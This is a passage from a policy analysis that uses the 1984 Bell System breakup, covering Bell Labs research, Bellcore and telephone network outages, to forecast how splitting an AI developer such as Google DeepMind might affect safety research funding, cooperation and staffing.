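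Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar pattern after a court split Standard Oil into 34 companies in 1911. Standard Oil had used its pipelines and deals with railways to shut out other drillers and refiners, much as Bell used its local networks. After the breakup, patenting in oil-related fields rose by 14.9% compared with similar fields, with an interval of 5.3% to 24.6%.

The oil result is weaker evidence than the Bell result. Records from before 1910 seldom name a patent's owner, so Watzinger and Schnitzer identified oil-related fields by searching the titles and owner names of patents from 1931 to 1940 for the word "oil". That method tends to pick fields where oil inventions had done well by the 1930s, whatever the reason. The spread of cars would probably have encouraged such inventions even without a breakup.

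Customers also got existing technology sooner. Bolter and colleagues describe the old Bell System as quick to invent but slow to offer new services, and show that long-distance carriers' optical fibre lines quadrupled in length between 1985 and 1988. Patents don't measure this kind of progress. This progress matters for AI safety too, because a known safety method protects people only once a developer uses it.

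### Bell's own patents

It is harder to estimate what Bell would have invented without the breakup, because there was no second Bell to compare it with. Watzinger and Schnitzer instead used a weighted mix of companies, with the weights that best matched Bell's patent counts up to 1981: 49% IBM, 40% Kodak and 11% General Electric. After 1982, Bell's successors, including the regional companies and Bellcore, filed 107 fewer patents a year than this mix. Bell had previously filed about 450 a year.

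The estimated fall depends on the method. A related technique that compares Bell with only IBM and Kodak gives a loss of 196 patents a year, or 44%. IBM is an awkward comparison because the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement. If that led IBM to invent more, both estimates overstate Bell's decline. Even the larger loss is much smaller than the 1,065 extra patents a year, which already accounts for Bell's decline.

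However, the number of important patents, meaning those in the top tenth of their field by later citations, seems to have risen by about 16 a year, from an average of 42.5. Watzinger and Schnitzer suggest that Bell, as a monopoly, had neglected inventions that would hurt its existing business. Their example is an answering machine that Clarence Hickman built at Bell Labs in 1934. AT&T kept it secret because it feared people would make fewer calls if a machine might record them.

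But other measures of quality give different results. One, which compares each patent's wording with that of earlier and later patents, shows either no clear change or an increase in top patents. Another, based on the stock market's reaction to each patent, shows about 22 fewer top patents a year. Citation counts are biased upward because other companies filed more patents after the breakup, which gave Bell's more chances to be cited. The stock market measure is biased downward because competition probably made any given Bell patent worth less to shareholders. It's safer to conclude that Bell's output of important patents held steady than that it rose by 37%.

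### Research at Bell Labs after 1984

AT&T's managers promised to keep funding basic research, and at first they did. Noll (1987), in *Bell system R&D activities*, found no major change in staff or funding, but expected more secrecy and worried about how stable the funding would be. Economics research at Bell Labs, however, disappeared almost at once. Its economists had mostly studied regulation, and Penzias saw little reason to keep that work when most of AT&T's remaining business was, or soon would be, unregulated.

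Seven years after the breakup, the research division at Bell Labs had changed little in headcount or share of the budget. *Bell Labs Reorganizes Research for More Competitive Environment* (*Physics Today*, 1991) reported that the division had about 1,200 scientists, as in 1984. Research still received about a tenth of the laboratory's budget, which had grown from $1.6 billion in 1981 to $2.9 billion.

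Much of that growth was inflation. American consumer prices rose by about half over the decade, so $1.6 billion in 1981 was worth about $2.4 billion in 1991, and the real increase was about 21%. Measured from the Office of Technology Assessment's figure of $2 billion for 1982, the real increase was only about 3%. By either measure, the budget didn't shrink, even though about 7,000 of the laboratory's 25,000 staff had left for other parts of the old Bell System.

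But the kind of research had begun to change. In July 1990 Penzias told the research staff that the days of university-style research were over. Each of the 15 laboratory directors became the contact for one of AT&T's businesses. Over about five years, the balance between physical science and software would shift from 60:40 to 40:60, and the physics budget and staff would shrink by 15% to 20%. Some were unimpressed, including Peter Littlewood, a theoretical physicist who called the reorganisation a "damp squib". Others applied for university jobs.

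In the reorganisation, the laboratory that did the most basic physics grew by about 50%, to some 120 researchers, but only because it absorbed groups from elsewhere in Bell Labs. Staff had the impression that fewer people overall were doing basic physics. In 1984 C. Kumar Patel, who ran the materials division, had joked that anyone who saw a drift towards applied work was better than he was at measuring second and third derivatives. By 1991 he said, "I can measure a derivative now," apparently conceding that the drift had become noticeable.

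A shorter research horizon could rule out work like Linn Mollenauer's. For about a decade, Mollenauer's group studied solitons, pulses of light that keep their shape as they travel through glass fibre. Few people at AT&T saw a use for them until British researchers invented a better optical amplifier, which made solitons promising for undersea cables. AT&T's developers could then draw on years of results. A manager who demanded a product within two years would probably have stopped the project long before that.

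Noll later extended the counts of research staff to 2001. The figures, from *Telecommunication Basic Research* (2003), cover all the companies that came out of the Bell System:

| Year | Researchers |
|---|---|
| 1960 | about 1,000 |
| 1981 | 1,200 |
| 1997 | about 1,920 |
| 2001 | 1,570 |

Even after a late decline, there were 31% more researchers in 2001 than before the breakup. If their number had kept growing at the slow pace of 1960 to 1981, it would have reached only about 1,430. Total spending on research and development rose from $3.2 billion in 1981 to $6 billion in 2001, but prices almost doubled over the same period, so real spending hardly changed. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) nevertheless calls the increase significant growth.

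Their work had changed much more. In the report of the 2003 workshop, Noll estimated that more than 90% of what Bell called research had been basic a few decades earlier, and said the feeling in 2003 was that only 10% was. If those shares are applied to the staff counts, the number of basic researchers would have fallen by 85%, from about 1,080 in 1981 to about 160 in 2001, while the total rose by almost a third.

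That drop is a rough guess based on impressions. The National Research Council similarly heard that 80% to 90% of research at the former Bell laboratories was short-term. But Noll's workshop was coordinated with the council's study, and many workshop participants had run Bell laboratories and wanted government money for basic research. The old figure of 90% may also be too high. Penzias said that university-style research had grown up only since the 1960s and that the transistor came from a more directed organisation. Even if only half of the researchers did basic work in 1981 and a fifth did in 2001, their number would have fallen from 600 to about 310.

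### From giving away to selling

The breakup also changed what Bell Labs did with its results. Penzias told the MIT seminar in April 1984 that AT&T had given some information away because it couldn't enter new businesses. Now that it could, he said, it would sell or trade what it knew. New discoveries might appear in patents before papers, and published reports might contain less technical detail.

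Before the breakup, AT&T had more than 400 patent licensees in the United States and 200 abroad. Communications News' *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much* (1983) reported that the laboratory would no longer be legally required to license outsiders, except for technology that the local companies needed. In 1991 Richard Howard, who ran the new silicon laboratory, said that Bell Labs "aggressively protects its intellectual property".

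Penzias also argued that secrecy would have limits. Bell Labs needed other laboratories' findings and had to offer its own in exchange, and good scientists would leave if they couldn't publish. IBM, he noted, had always faced competition and still published about as many papers per dollar of research as Bell did. These pressures encourage companies to publish papers more than to share tools and techniques, which a company can keep to itself while its scientists publish the general idea.

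No study has measured how much less Bell shared. After the breakup, inventors in telecommunications cited Bell's patents about a quarter less often compared with inventors in similar fields. Watzinger and Schnitzer treat this as a sign that invention had moved in new directions. It could also mean that Bell's technology had become harder to obtain, and the citation data fit both explanations.

The loss of openness came mainly from AT&T's new freedom to use its own inventions. A court that split an AI developer without letting it into new markets wouldn't necessarily cause the same change. Frontier developers can already sell almost anything they invent, so they have always had the reason for secrecy that Bell gained with the breakup.

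### How much of the later decline the breakup caused

By the early 2000s, Bell's research was in serious trouble. AT&T had split itself again, and the telecommunications industry had crashed. The 1984 breakup can't explain all of the decline, since the worst cuts came nearly twenty years later. The last column of the table is a judgement based on timing and likely causes.

| Change | When | Part played by the 1984 breakup |
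|---|---|---|
| Research loses the charge on local telephone bills | 1984 | All of it |
| AT&T starts to sell or trade its findings | From 1984 | Most of it, through the freedom to enter new markets |
| Research turns towards business needs | From 1990 | Large, though competition had begun earlier |
| AT&T divides the research staff between two companies | 1995–96 | Indirect |
| Researchers fall from about 1,920 to 1,570 | 1997–2001 | Small |
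| AT&T cuts its own laboratory's research from almost $140 million to under $60 million | 2001–04 | Small, except that it left research exposed |
| Industry's share of papers in a leading journal falls from about 70% to 7% | 1970–2003 | Unclear |

The 1990 shift toward making research pay is the hardest change to divide between the breakup and competition. Regulators had let customers attach other companies' equipment to the network since 1968, and by the end of 1984 rival carriers already had 15% to 20% of long-distance traffic. AT&T would have faced some pressure to make its research pay even if it had stayed whole. But a whole Bell could have kept drawing revenue from local customers, most of whom had no alternative, and so could have delayed or softened the change.

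In 1995 AT&T voluntarily split again so that it could compete harder in wireless and cable. Its equipment business became Lucent Technologies, which took the Bell Labs name and most of the researchers, while about a quarter went to a new AT&T laboratory. The 1984 breakup had made this split more likely, because AT&T no longer owned its equipment business's largest customers. Research staff across the Bell family were close to their peak in 1997, so the split itself didn't lead to immediate cuts.

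Telephone companies had borrowed heavily to build networks that customers didn't need, and when the industry crashed after 2000, they stopped buying equipment. Lucent spent roughly 1% of its revenue on Bell Labs, so the research budget fell when revenue did. AT&T's laboratory lost more than half its funding in three years as revenue from traditional telephone service fell.

The breakup left research dependent on income that a crash could destroy, though it didn't cause the crash itself. Before the breakup, according to the National Research Council, telephone companies paid for most research through a charge on calls, and they benefited when every supplier could use the results. Afterwards, equipment makers paid for most of it. They preferred to keep their findings private, and their sales rose and fell with the telephone companies' building plans. The old charge would have been a steadier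 source of income, but it would still have been at risk because customers were giving up landlines for mobile phones and the internet.

AT&T's competitors didn't fill the gap. MCI and most other carriers had done little research before 1984 and could use whatever others published. Noll (1991) argued in *The future of AT&T Bell Labs and telecommunications research* that it was no longer fair for AT&T to pay most of the industry's research bill, and proposed a national institute funded by a tax on every carrier's revenue.

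Companies that no court had broken up were also retreating from long-term science. The National Research Council describes a downturn in many areas of American industrial research. In its figures, industry's share of papers in *IEEE Transactions on Communications* fell from 70% to 7%. These figures cover the whole industry and begin 14 years before the breakup, and the two end points don't show how much of the fall came before 1984. Universities also published more, which would have lowered industry's share even if companies had published as much as ever. But for that to explain the entire drop, the journal would have had to publish ten times as many papers.

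At two major conferences in 2005, American companies gave 50 of the 1,352 papers. Lucent gave six, and AT&T wasn't among the companies that gave more than one. A reviewer of the council's report suggested that some companies may have kept doing research but increasingly recorded it in patents and technical standards instead of papers. The council thinks a real decline in long-term research is much more likely.

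Noll's workshop report offers an explanation that covers both Bell and the companies that were not broken up. Firms with a monopoly or near monopoly, such as the old Bell System, IBM in its prime and Microsoft in 2003, can fund basic research from monopoly profits, while firms in competitive markets find it hard to justify. On that view, research suffers when a firm loses market power, whether because of a court order, a rival or a new technology. A breakup mainly affects how soon that happens, so the effects of an order against an AI developer should be compared with the developer's likely future without one, in which it may lose market power anyway.

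### Why patents and basic research can move in opposite directions

Patents and basic research belong to different stages of the same process. A company patents something it can describe and hopes to sell or license, and competition usually strengthens the motive to do so. Basic research may not lead to a product for 10 to 20 years, and competition weakens the motive to fund it because rivals share the benefit and the company may not survive long enough to receive its own share.

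Patenting can also lag behind changes in basic research. Watzinger and Schnitzer's figures end in 1990, only seven years after the separation, when inventors could still use what Bell Labs had learned in the 1960s and 1970s. If basic research had stopped in 1984, patenting might have stayed high through 1990 and fallen only later. Watzinger and Schnitzer point out that Bell scientists did work between 1982 and 1990 that later won four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, which is good evidence that basic research survived the first years. But some of that work began under the old funding, including the discovery behind the 1998 physics prize, which dates from 1982.

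Even without the delay, Bell's patents would be a poor measure of its basic research. Research received only about a tenth of the laboratory's budget, so the other nine-tenths probably produced most of the patents. Managers could have halved the research division without changing the total number of patents much.

In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the economics of competition and innovation and found no convincing reason to expect AT&T to innovate less after the breakup. This fits what Watzinger and Schnitzer later found for important patents. But the office noted that economists had studied innovation as a whole and had said little about basic research. In 1981 only seven of 110 American information technology firms with research programmes did any basic research. The office warned that data on Bell's research might take five or ten years to show a trend, and that by then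 the trend could be difficult to reverse.

Safety research includes both types of work. Building a monitor that stops an AI agent from leaking a customer's data is close to Bell's product development. Customers will pay for such a monitor, so a breakup that increased competition could well lead to more of this work. The patent evidence is the better guide here, but it is little help in estimating how large the increase would be, because few safety methods have patents.

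Work on how neural networks reason, or on controlling systems more capable than today's, is more like basic research at Bell. Much of its value goes to other developers and the public, and customers rarely ask for it. At Alder, the invented developer with 120 core safety staff, 36 people worked on projects with a payoff more than 18 months away. The Bell evidence suggests their work would be the most at risk after a breakup, even if the successor companies employed more safety staff in total.

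The comparison with basic research is imperfect because AI moves much faster. Long-term research at Bell could mean 20 years, while in an AI laboratory it may mean two. The shorter wait makes the work easier to justify to shareholders, but a cut would also do its damage sooner. At Bell, six years passed between the breakup and the reorganisation. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind (in 2025) and Anthropic (in 2026) turned towards nearer-term work without any breakup, so a similar move after a court order wouldn't prove that the order had caused it.

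## Shared research after the breakup: Bellcore and telephone network reliability

The breakup also divided the research that kept the telephone network working. This research is the part of the Bell record closest to AI safety work, because it mainly helps prevent a whole system from failing, and the company that pays for it keeps only a little of the benefit. From 1984 the seven regional companies jointly paid for much of it through Bellcore. They did so for almost 14 years, but sold Bellcore once they had become rivals. Routine telephone service doesn't seem to have worsened during that time. Large failures became more frequent in the early 1990s, though the breakup was only one of several possible causes.

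### Who kept the network running

Before 1984 the Bell System was responsible for the network from end to end, and AT&T told the roughly 1,500 independent telephone companies how to connect to its lines. According to Kuhn's *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network* (1997), AT&T for decades expected each of its switches, the machines that route calls, to be down for no more than two hours in 40 years, or three minutes a year.

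This was a target, and service sometimes fell well short of it. In the late 1960s, some local customers had serious trouble getting a dial tone. Bell's guaranteed return on investment encouraged it to build spare capacity. Some of the old redundancy may therefore have been wasteful, as Noam, an economist who had helped regulate New York's telephone companies, told Congress in *Network Reliability and Regulatory Oversight* (1991). So a cut in spare capacity after the breakup wouldn't prove that customers were worse off.

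The breakup split up the work of keeping the network reliable:

| Task | Before 1984 | After 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting technical standards | AT&T | Public standards bodies, where Bellcore represented the seven companies |
| Checking new equipment | AT&T and Western Electric | Bellcore tested it, and each company decided what to buy |
| Explaining failures in the field | Bell Labs | Bellcore and the equipment makers |
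| Arranging service in an emergency | An AT&T office in Washington | Bellcore for the local companies, with the government coordinating everyone |
| Overseeing the whole network | The Bell System | Nobody |

Judge Harold Greene, who oversaw the consent decree, required the regional companies to set up a common technical organisation, Bellcore, for national security and emergencies, according to Dinger's company history, *Telcordia Technologies, Inc.* The companies also had to treat all equipment suppliers equally, so they needed written requirements that any supplier could follow. Bellcore's requirements for local switches alone ran to 1,500 pages. Bellcore could report which requirements a product met but couldn't approve the product for purchase.

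Bellcore had a selfish reason to do research on standards. According to the MIT Research Program on Communications Policy, Bellcore executive Irwin Dorros explained in 1984 that whoever did the most research before a standards meeting usually had the most influence there. But he doubted that Bellcore's owners would give their standards away to the independent companies. He said that doing so would probably improve service, but that the owners seemed to care more about profits at that stage.

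### How Bellcore worked

Bellcore started with about 7,000 employees, some 4,000 of them from Bell Labs. Most did engineering and software work for the local networks. The applied-research department had about 350 people in 1984 and planned to reach 480 by the end of 1985. Its 1984 budget was $72 million, according to the American Institute of Physics magazine *Physics Today*.

Each owner paid a seventh of that budget, or about $10.3 million, however much of the research it used. A council with one vice-president from each company voted on the size of each project, which typically involved 20 or 30 people. A single company could request a special project, which needed majority approval. Funding for the rest of Bellcore was less protected because the owners chose and paid for most of its work project by project.

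The equal shares prevented free-riding within the group, at least until the contracts ran out. Each owner had signed a five-year contract and had to give three years' notice before leaving. Each owner paid $10.3 million and got the results of $72 million of research. While the seven companies served different regions, none had much of an edge over the others to lose by sharing those results, which is the loss considered in the earlier decision rule.

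The decree limited what Bellcore could do with its findings. It could build prototypes but couldn't manufacture equipment or design it for production. According to Dinger, staff joked that they might get into trouble with Judge Greene if a prototype looked too good. Bellcore also couldn't support its owners' ventures outside local telephone service, and at first it couldn't work for anyone but them.

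These limits had mixed effects on openness. Dorros said that Bellcore would publish what it was doing but not how. But Bellcore had good reason to give manufacturing techniques away, because it made nothing itself and its owners would benefit from cheaper equipment. Soon after the separation, Bell Labs, whose parent did make equipment, delayed publishing some joint research until it had applied for patents, while Bellcore wanted to publish at once.

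### Seven owners become rivals

US West, the regional company based in Colorado, was the first to give the required three years' notice, in about 1987. It complained that Bellcore no longer suited companies that competed with one another. According to Tech Monitor, it wanted research that it could keep to itself. It also planned its own 3,000-person research and marketing operation, which would cost $150 million a year on top of the $100 million it was paying Bellcore.

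Bellcore conceded that it would do private work for one owner and keep it from the others for two years. Previously, the other six owners could join any company's project at any time. Bellcore also cut the number of groups overseeing a core research project from 100 to five. US West stayed, but the owners no longer shared everything Bellcore learned.

Rivalry among Bellcore's owners grew as they moved into cable television and video. By 1994 US West owned 26% of Time Warner Entertainment, which ran a large cable system in the home market of Nynex, another owner. The Los Angeles Times' *Regional Bells May Spin Off Research Unit* (1994) quoted an analyst who thought it was getting harder to run a business that always needed consensus. Several owners feared that the others would learn about their projects, so they built up their own laboratories, often by hiring Bellcore's staff, and took secret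 projects to equipment makers.

In April 1995 the seven companies put Bellcore up for sale. Andrews reported in *Psst! Want to Buy a Research Lab?* that it still had about 6,000 employees and an annual budget of $1 billion, 80% of which came from its owners. But according to Hoke in *Bellcore May Find New Life After Sale*, many of its more talented senior researchers had been leaving quietly for several years. The budget and headcount alone would not have shown these departures.

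The owners had reasons besides rivalry to sell Bellcore. US West had complained almost from the start that Bellcore cost too much, and the ban on making equipment reduced what any owner could gain from its research. The owners also hoped a sale would free Bellcore from restrictions that applied to them. A joint laboratory without those restrictions might have lasted longer, although its owners would have had more valuable secrets to protect from one another.

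Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a defence and research contractor, agreed to buy Bellcore for about $700 million and completed the purchase on 14 November 1997, according to SAIC. Bellcore's chief executive said SAIC was getting a $650 million software business and a $350 million professional services business. The company, renamed Telcordia in 1999, had to find customers beyond its former owners and, according to the National Research Council, radically changed the scope and direction of its research. It cut 2,000 jobs after the telecommunications crash. Even so, SAIC later sold it for $1.35 billion, according to Converge Digest's *SAIC to Sell Telcordia for $1.35 Billion*.

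### The warning of 1989

While the owners were arguing about Bellcore, a National Research Council committee studied whether the telephone network would survive a disaster. In 1989 the committee warned that the network was becoming more vulnerable and that competition was reducing companies' incentive to build in redundancy. Spare routes protect against severe but unlikely events, and customers seldom choose a telephone company for its disaster readiness, so a company with thin profit margins will be tempted not to build them.

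Competition also created more networks, but the National Academies committee thought they were less useful as backups for one another than their number suggested. Several companies often laid their cables along the same route, so one accident could cut them all, and incompatible equipment made it hard to move calls from a damaged network to a working one. Rival networks would help with isolated damage, but much less if a widespread disaster or a planned attack hit several places at once.

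The committee blamed technology at least as much. One optical fibre could replace dozens of copper cables, so companies needed fewer routes. A digital switch could serve tens of thousands of customers in several towns. Companies were also moving call control into separate signalling networks that relied on a few computers, and new services gave customers access to some of the software.

An unbroken Bell System would probably have adopted most of this technology too. Fibre in local networks grew from 0.5 million miles in 1986 to more than 3 million by the end of 1990, according to GAO's *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), a study by Congress's auditors. The committee's claim about incentives is plausible, but the committee didn't measure how much redundancy competition had removed. It also wrote that calling the network's emergency capabilities "near collapse" would be an exaggeration.

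### The outages of 1988 to 1991

A run of large failures had already begun. The main ones had quite different causes:

| Date | What went wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| May 1988 | Fire in an Illinois Bell switching office in Hinsdale | Tens of thousands of homes and businesses lost service, many for weeks |
| 15 January 1990 | Software fault in AT&T's long-distance switches | Over 50 million calls failed in nine hours |
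| 4 January 1991 | Cut fibre cable near New York | 6 million homes lost long-distance service, and two commodity exchanges shut |
| June and July 1991 | Software fault in local companies' signalling computers | Millions of customers lost local service in California and several eastern states |
| 17 September 1991 | Power failure at an AT&T switching centre in New York | Airlines cancelled or delayed 1,174 flights |

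The January 1990 failure began with an upgrade meant to make AT&T's switches process calls faster. When a switch recovered from a fault, it sent messages to its neighbours. If two arrived close together, a defect made the receiving switch overwrite essential data with the second message. That switch then reset itself and handed over to a backup, which could fail in the same way. When the switch recovered, it sent out more messages and set off the same fault elsewhere. The cycle spread through all 114 switches, as *All Circuits are Busy Now* explains. The whole failure took place within AT&T, on equipment it controlled.

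The failures in the summer of 1991 involved signalling computers made by DSC Communications of Texas. DSC had issued a software patch to correct an earlier mistake. An employee had typed a 6 instead of a D in one 23-character line, according to a report by DSC and Bellcore described in Deseret News' *Typo disrupted phone service to 12 million last summer* (1991). DSC had skipped major testing because it thought the change was too small to need it.

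The breakup may have played a part here, since the local companies now bought from more suppliers. Noam told Congress that competition had led companies to introduce new software faster and test it for less time. But AT&T's 1990 failure shows that a company could also make a disastrous mistake in its own network, so the evidence doesn't show which industry structure led to better testing.

The breakup's role is clearer in how the companies handled warnings. DSC's equipment failed in Los Angeles on 10 June, 16 days before the outage around Washington and Baltimore. Pacific Bell, which served Los Angeles, never officially notified Bell Atlantic, and some of Bell Atlantic's key operations staff didn't know about the first failure. Federal investigators concluded that better information sharing could have prevented or reduced the later outages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Outages Linked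 to Phone Firms’ Failure to Share Information*. Both companies part-owned Bellcore, whose engineers helped trace the fault afterwards, but joint ownership of the laboratory hadn't given its owners a working system for warning one another.

The September failure was simpler. AT&T's New York centre had been running on its own power, but a rectifier that should have supplied current from the diesel generator had stopped working. Staff didn't notice, and the reserve battery ran down. AT&T admitted that staff hadn't followed its procedures, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *AT&T Tells FCC of Its Plan to Avoid Outages in Future*.

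Competition gave some customers an alternative when the Hinsdale fire put the switching office out of action. Businesses prevented some losses by using mobile phones, but mobile networks had too little capacity to replace the whole local network.

### Making companies report their failures

Before 1990 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had done little to oversee reliability and had only limited information about outages. In late 1991 it set up the Network Reliability Council, a group of more than 30 leaders from telephone companies, equipment makers, customers and state regulators. From April 1992 telephone companies had to notify the FCC within 90 minutes of any outage that affected at least 50,000 customers and lasted half an hour or more. They had to send a full report within 30 days.

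The council soon recommended a threshold of 30,000 customers, and companies began using it voluntarily. In 1994 the FCC made the lower threshold compulsory. It also required companies to identify the root cause of each outage and consider whether any of the industry's recommended practices could have prevented it. A permanent industry committee run by ATIS, a standards organisation, studied the reports for trends (ATIS, *Network Reliability Steering Committee 2008-2009 Biennial Report*, 2010).

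Public reports of network failures address a free-rider problem that a joint research budget can't. Suppose a call crosses the networks of three companies, each of which works 99.99% of the time. The call then has about a 0.03% chance of failing. If one company spends enough to cut its own failures by 90%, that chance falls only to 0.021%. Customers may not notice the improvement or know which company made it, so each company has an incentive to let its rivals pay for reliability. Public reports at least show which network failed. Noam wanted the government to go further and link the prices companies could charge to an index of their reliability.

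New rules in 2005 extended the reporting requirement to mobile, satellite and cable companies but made the reports confidential. Even the industry committee could no longer see the full data and had to rely on what its members volunteered.

### Did reliability fall?

No comparable national record covers the years before and after 1984, because the FCC began monitoring service quality only when the breakup took effect. Of the five measures it collected from 1985 to 1990, only two continued in a comparable form: delays in getting a dial tone and customers' ratings of their service. In *Quality-of-Service Measurement and the Federal Communications Commission*, Kraushaar reports that neither measure showed an obvious decline in service quality. The FCC's investigators also found "virtually no evidence" in 1991 that overall reliability had worsened.

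Large outages did increase. GAO counted 24 that met the FCC's original threshold from April to September 1990, 43 in the same months of 1991 and 54 in those of 1992. The first two figures come from the same survey of companies, so the 79% rise between them is probably real. The 1992 figure comes from compulsory reports, which may have included outages that the survey missed. The count could also rise without faults becoming more common, because companies were moving more customers onto each switch and cable. A fault that once affected 20,000 people could then affect 60,000 and meet the threshold.

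Software reliability then seems to have improved. GAO found that software failures cut off 37 million customers in 1990 and 1991, compared with about 5 million in the outage reports for April 1992 to March 1994. The later reports exclude smaller outages, but subtracting the customers affected by all the smaller outages in GAO's survey, whatever their cause, would still leave at least 15 million in the earlier total. The response to the 1991 failures may have helped, though nobody has separated its effect from that of better equipment. By 1998 signalling failures were still falling, while cable cuts, power problems and procedural errors were rising, according to a summary of industry data in NANOG's *Latest outage analysis from the telephone companies*.

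Kuhn put the network's availability from 1992 to 1994 at better than 99.999%, or about five minutes of lost service a year. The outage reports suggest it was lower, nearer 99.99%. They add up to 17.1 billion lost customer-minutes in two years. With roughly 150 million telephone lines in the country, that is about 57 minutes per line each year, or 32 if overloads are excluded, since many calls still got through during them. These totals leave out the small outages that companies didn't have to report. Bellcore's objective for local networks was 99.93%, which allowed about six hours of lost service a year.

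These figures suggest that everyday reliability held up after the breakup, while rare, large failures became more common for a few years. Without records from before 1984, it is impossible to say how much of that rise the breakup caused.

Bellcore's history suggests that a jointly owned laboratory can support research on a shared system for about a decade if its owners pay equal shares, sign multiyear contracts and don't yet compete much. The first warning came about eight years before the owners decided to sell, when one of them gave notice and demanded private research. Owners then set up their own laboratories and hired away staff, and senior researchers left while the budget still looked healthy. Companies formed by splitting an AI developer would probably sell to the same customers from the start, so a joint safety laboratory could face these pressures within months. A legal duty to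 report failures may last longer, since a company can't withdraw from it when the other members become rivals. According to ATIS, the industry committee that grew out of the 1991 outages still meets the FCC every quarter, nearly three decades after the owners sold Bellcore.

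## Forecasting the effect of breaking up an AI developer

The Bell breakup separated the local telephone networks from the businesses that depended on them. A court could divide an AI company in several other ways, and the effect on the company's safety research would depend mostly on which parts the court separated.

| What the court separates | Who then pays for safety research | Computing power and model access | Competitive pressure | Researchers |
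|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory from its parent's search or advertising business | The laboratory's own customers and investors | It keeps its model but may lose its parent's chips | Rises, especially if the parent builds a replacement | Most go with the laboratory, and some leave |
| A laboratory from a cloud provider | Whoever owns the laboratory afterwards | It keeps its model and rents chips | Rises if rivals can rent chips on equal terms | Few have to move |
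| A cloud investor from its stake in a laboratory | The same laboratory, though new capital may cost more | No change unless supply contracts end | Little change at first | Nobody has to move |
| One laboratory into several rivals | Each successor, from its own sales | Each can copy the model, but they must divide the chips | Rises most | The court splits existing teams |

### A laboratory from its parent: DeepMind and Google

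Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023. In the search case, the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, not DeepMind. So far, separating DeepMind is only a proposal from some campaigners and academics.

If a court separated DeepMind from Google, Google's search and advertising profits would no longer pay for DeepMind's safety researchers. DeepMind would need money from investors and customers, perhaps including Google. It would presumably keep its models, but Google owns the chips DeepMind trains them on. The safety researchers would therefore depend on a contract to supply those chips, which the court would have to write or approve.

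Supporters think separating AI laboratories from companies such as Google and Microsoft would make AI development safer. Search profits let Google spend more on AI than its AI revenue would cover, so cutting off that money would make the largest models harder to finance. They also expect two independent laboratories to agree on precautions more easily than Google and Microsoft, which compete in many other markets and whose executives may worry less about AI risk.

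Opponents reply that a laboratory without advertising income would have to compete harder for revenue. Inside Google, the laboratory can justify its cost by improving search and phones, and a monopoly can afford to leave some research unsold for years. After a breakup, Google would still need AI for its products, so it would probably build or buy another laboratory, which could leave one more frontier developer competing.

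Recent events weaken the claim that Google shelters DeepMind from commercial pressure. In August 2026 DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, stepped down as chief executive. His deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, now runs the division as senior vice-president, according to AFP's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). Zhao (2026), in a Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn, says the change draws DeepMind further into Google's business and shifts its research towards the Gemini models, the newest of which was months late. A forecaster should therefore compare an independent DeepMind with the more commercial laboratory it is becoming inside Google.

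DeepMind doesn't seem to need independence to cooperate with rivals, either. In September 2026 OpenAI revealed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). A separation could make some cooperation harder. Two teams inside Google can agree to delay a model because antitrust law generally treats them as one company. If a court split them into separate, competing companies, the same agreement might be illegal.

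A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). A newly separated laboratory couldn't count on an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), dismiss the industry's request for one as "a ruse".

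Whether an independent DeepMind would hold back a profitable but risky model would depend on who controlled it. If Google gave its shareholders DeepMind shares, the new company would have the same profit-seeking owners as Google. DeepMind could turn down revenue more easily if a foundation or its founders held the deciding votes, as at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone who proposes a separation on safety grounds therefore needs to specify who would control the new company.

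A court that transfers a laboratory to a new owner can't make its researchers stay, and some are leaving Google even without a court order. Jeff Dean, who joined Google in 1999, left in August 2026 with four other leading researchers to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate machine-learning research. Google invested in the company and agreed to provide its cloud computing, according to Zhao. Two months earlier, another leading DeepMind researcher had moved to Anthropic, according to *Alphabet-Schock* (2026), a German stock-market report.

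A breakup would probably speed up such moves, because staff would be reconsidering their jobs and rivals would know it. A forecaster should track where people go as well as how many leave, because a safety researcher who moved from DeepMind to Anthropic would still be doing safety research, while one who left to help automate AI development might not be.

### A laboratory from its cloud provider

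A court could also separate Google's cloud computing business from DeepMind, leaving the advertising business with either one. This would resemble the Bell breakup more closely than the other options. The cloud company might have to serve every AI developer on equal terms, much as the local telephone companies had to serve every long-distance carrier.

If the laboratory stayed with the advertising business, safety research would keep its existing source of funding. The researchers would still have access to the model's internal workings. But their employer would have to rent the chips they use, so a manager who had treated spare chips as almost free would see a bill for each experiment.

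Anthropic shows that a developer can do a lot of safety research without owning a cloud business. But its founders control the company and may care more about safety than the owners of a separated laboratory would. A separated laboratory might also have to commit to minimum payments for computing, as Anthropic has.

Competitive pressure would probably rise, because smaller developers could rent chips that Google might otherwise have kept for itself. More developers could run safety experiments on large models, but each would have more rivals to worry about when deciding whether to delay a release.

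A court might doubt that such a separation is practical. Two federal judges have found Google to be an illegal monopolist, and neither broke it up. Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group, called the decisions "cowardice" in an interview for *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026). Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University put more of the blame on the enforcers. Google had argued that separating its advertising technology from its infrastructure was next to impossible, though Kshirsagar pointed out that it also advertises how well its AI can rewrite code. He thinks the government lacked the engineering expertise to rebut Google's argument.

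The same dispute would arise over an AI laboratory whose software runs on its parent's chips. An enforcer would need engineers who could show how long moving the software to new systems would take and what it would cost. Their estimate would also help forecast the effect on safety research, since safety experiments might have to wait while staff moved the main product.

### A cloud investor from its stake in a laboratory

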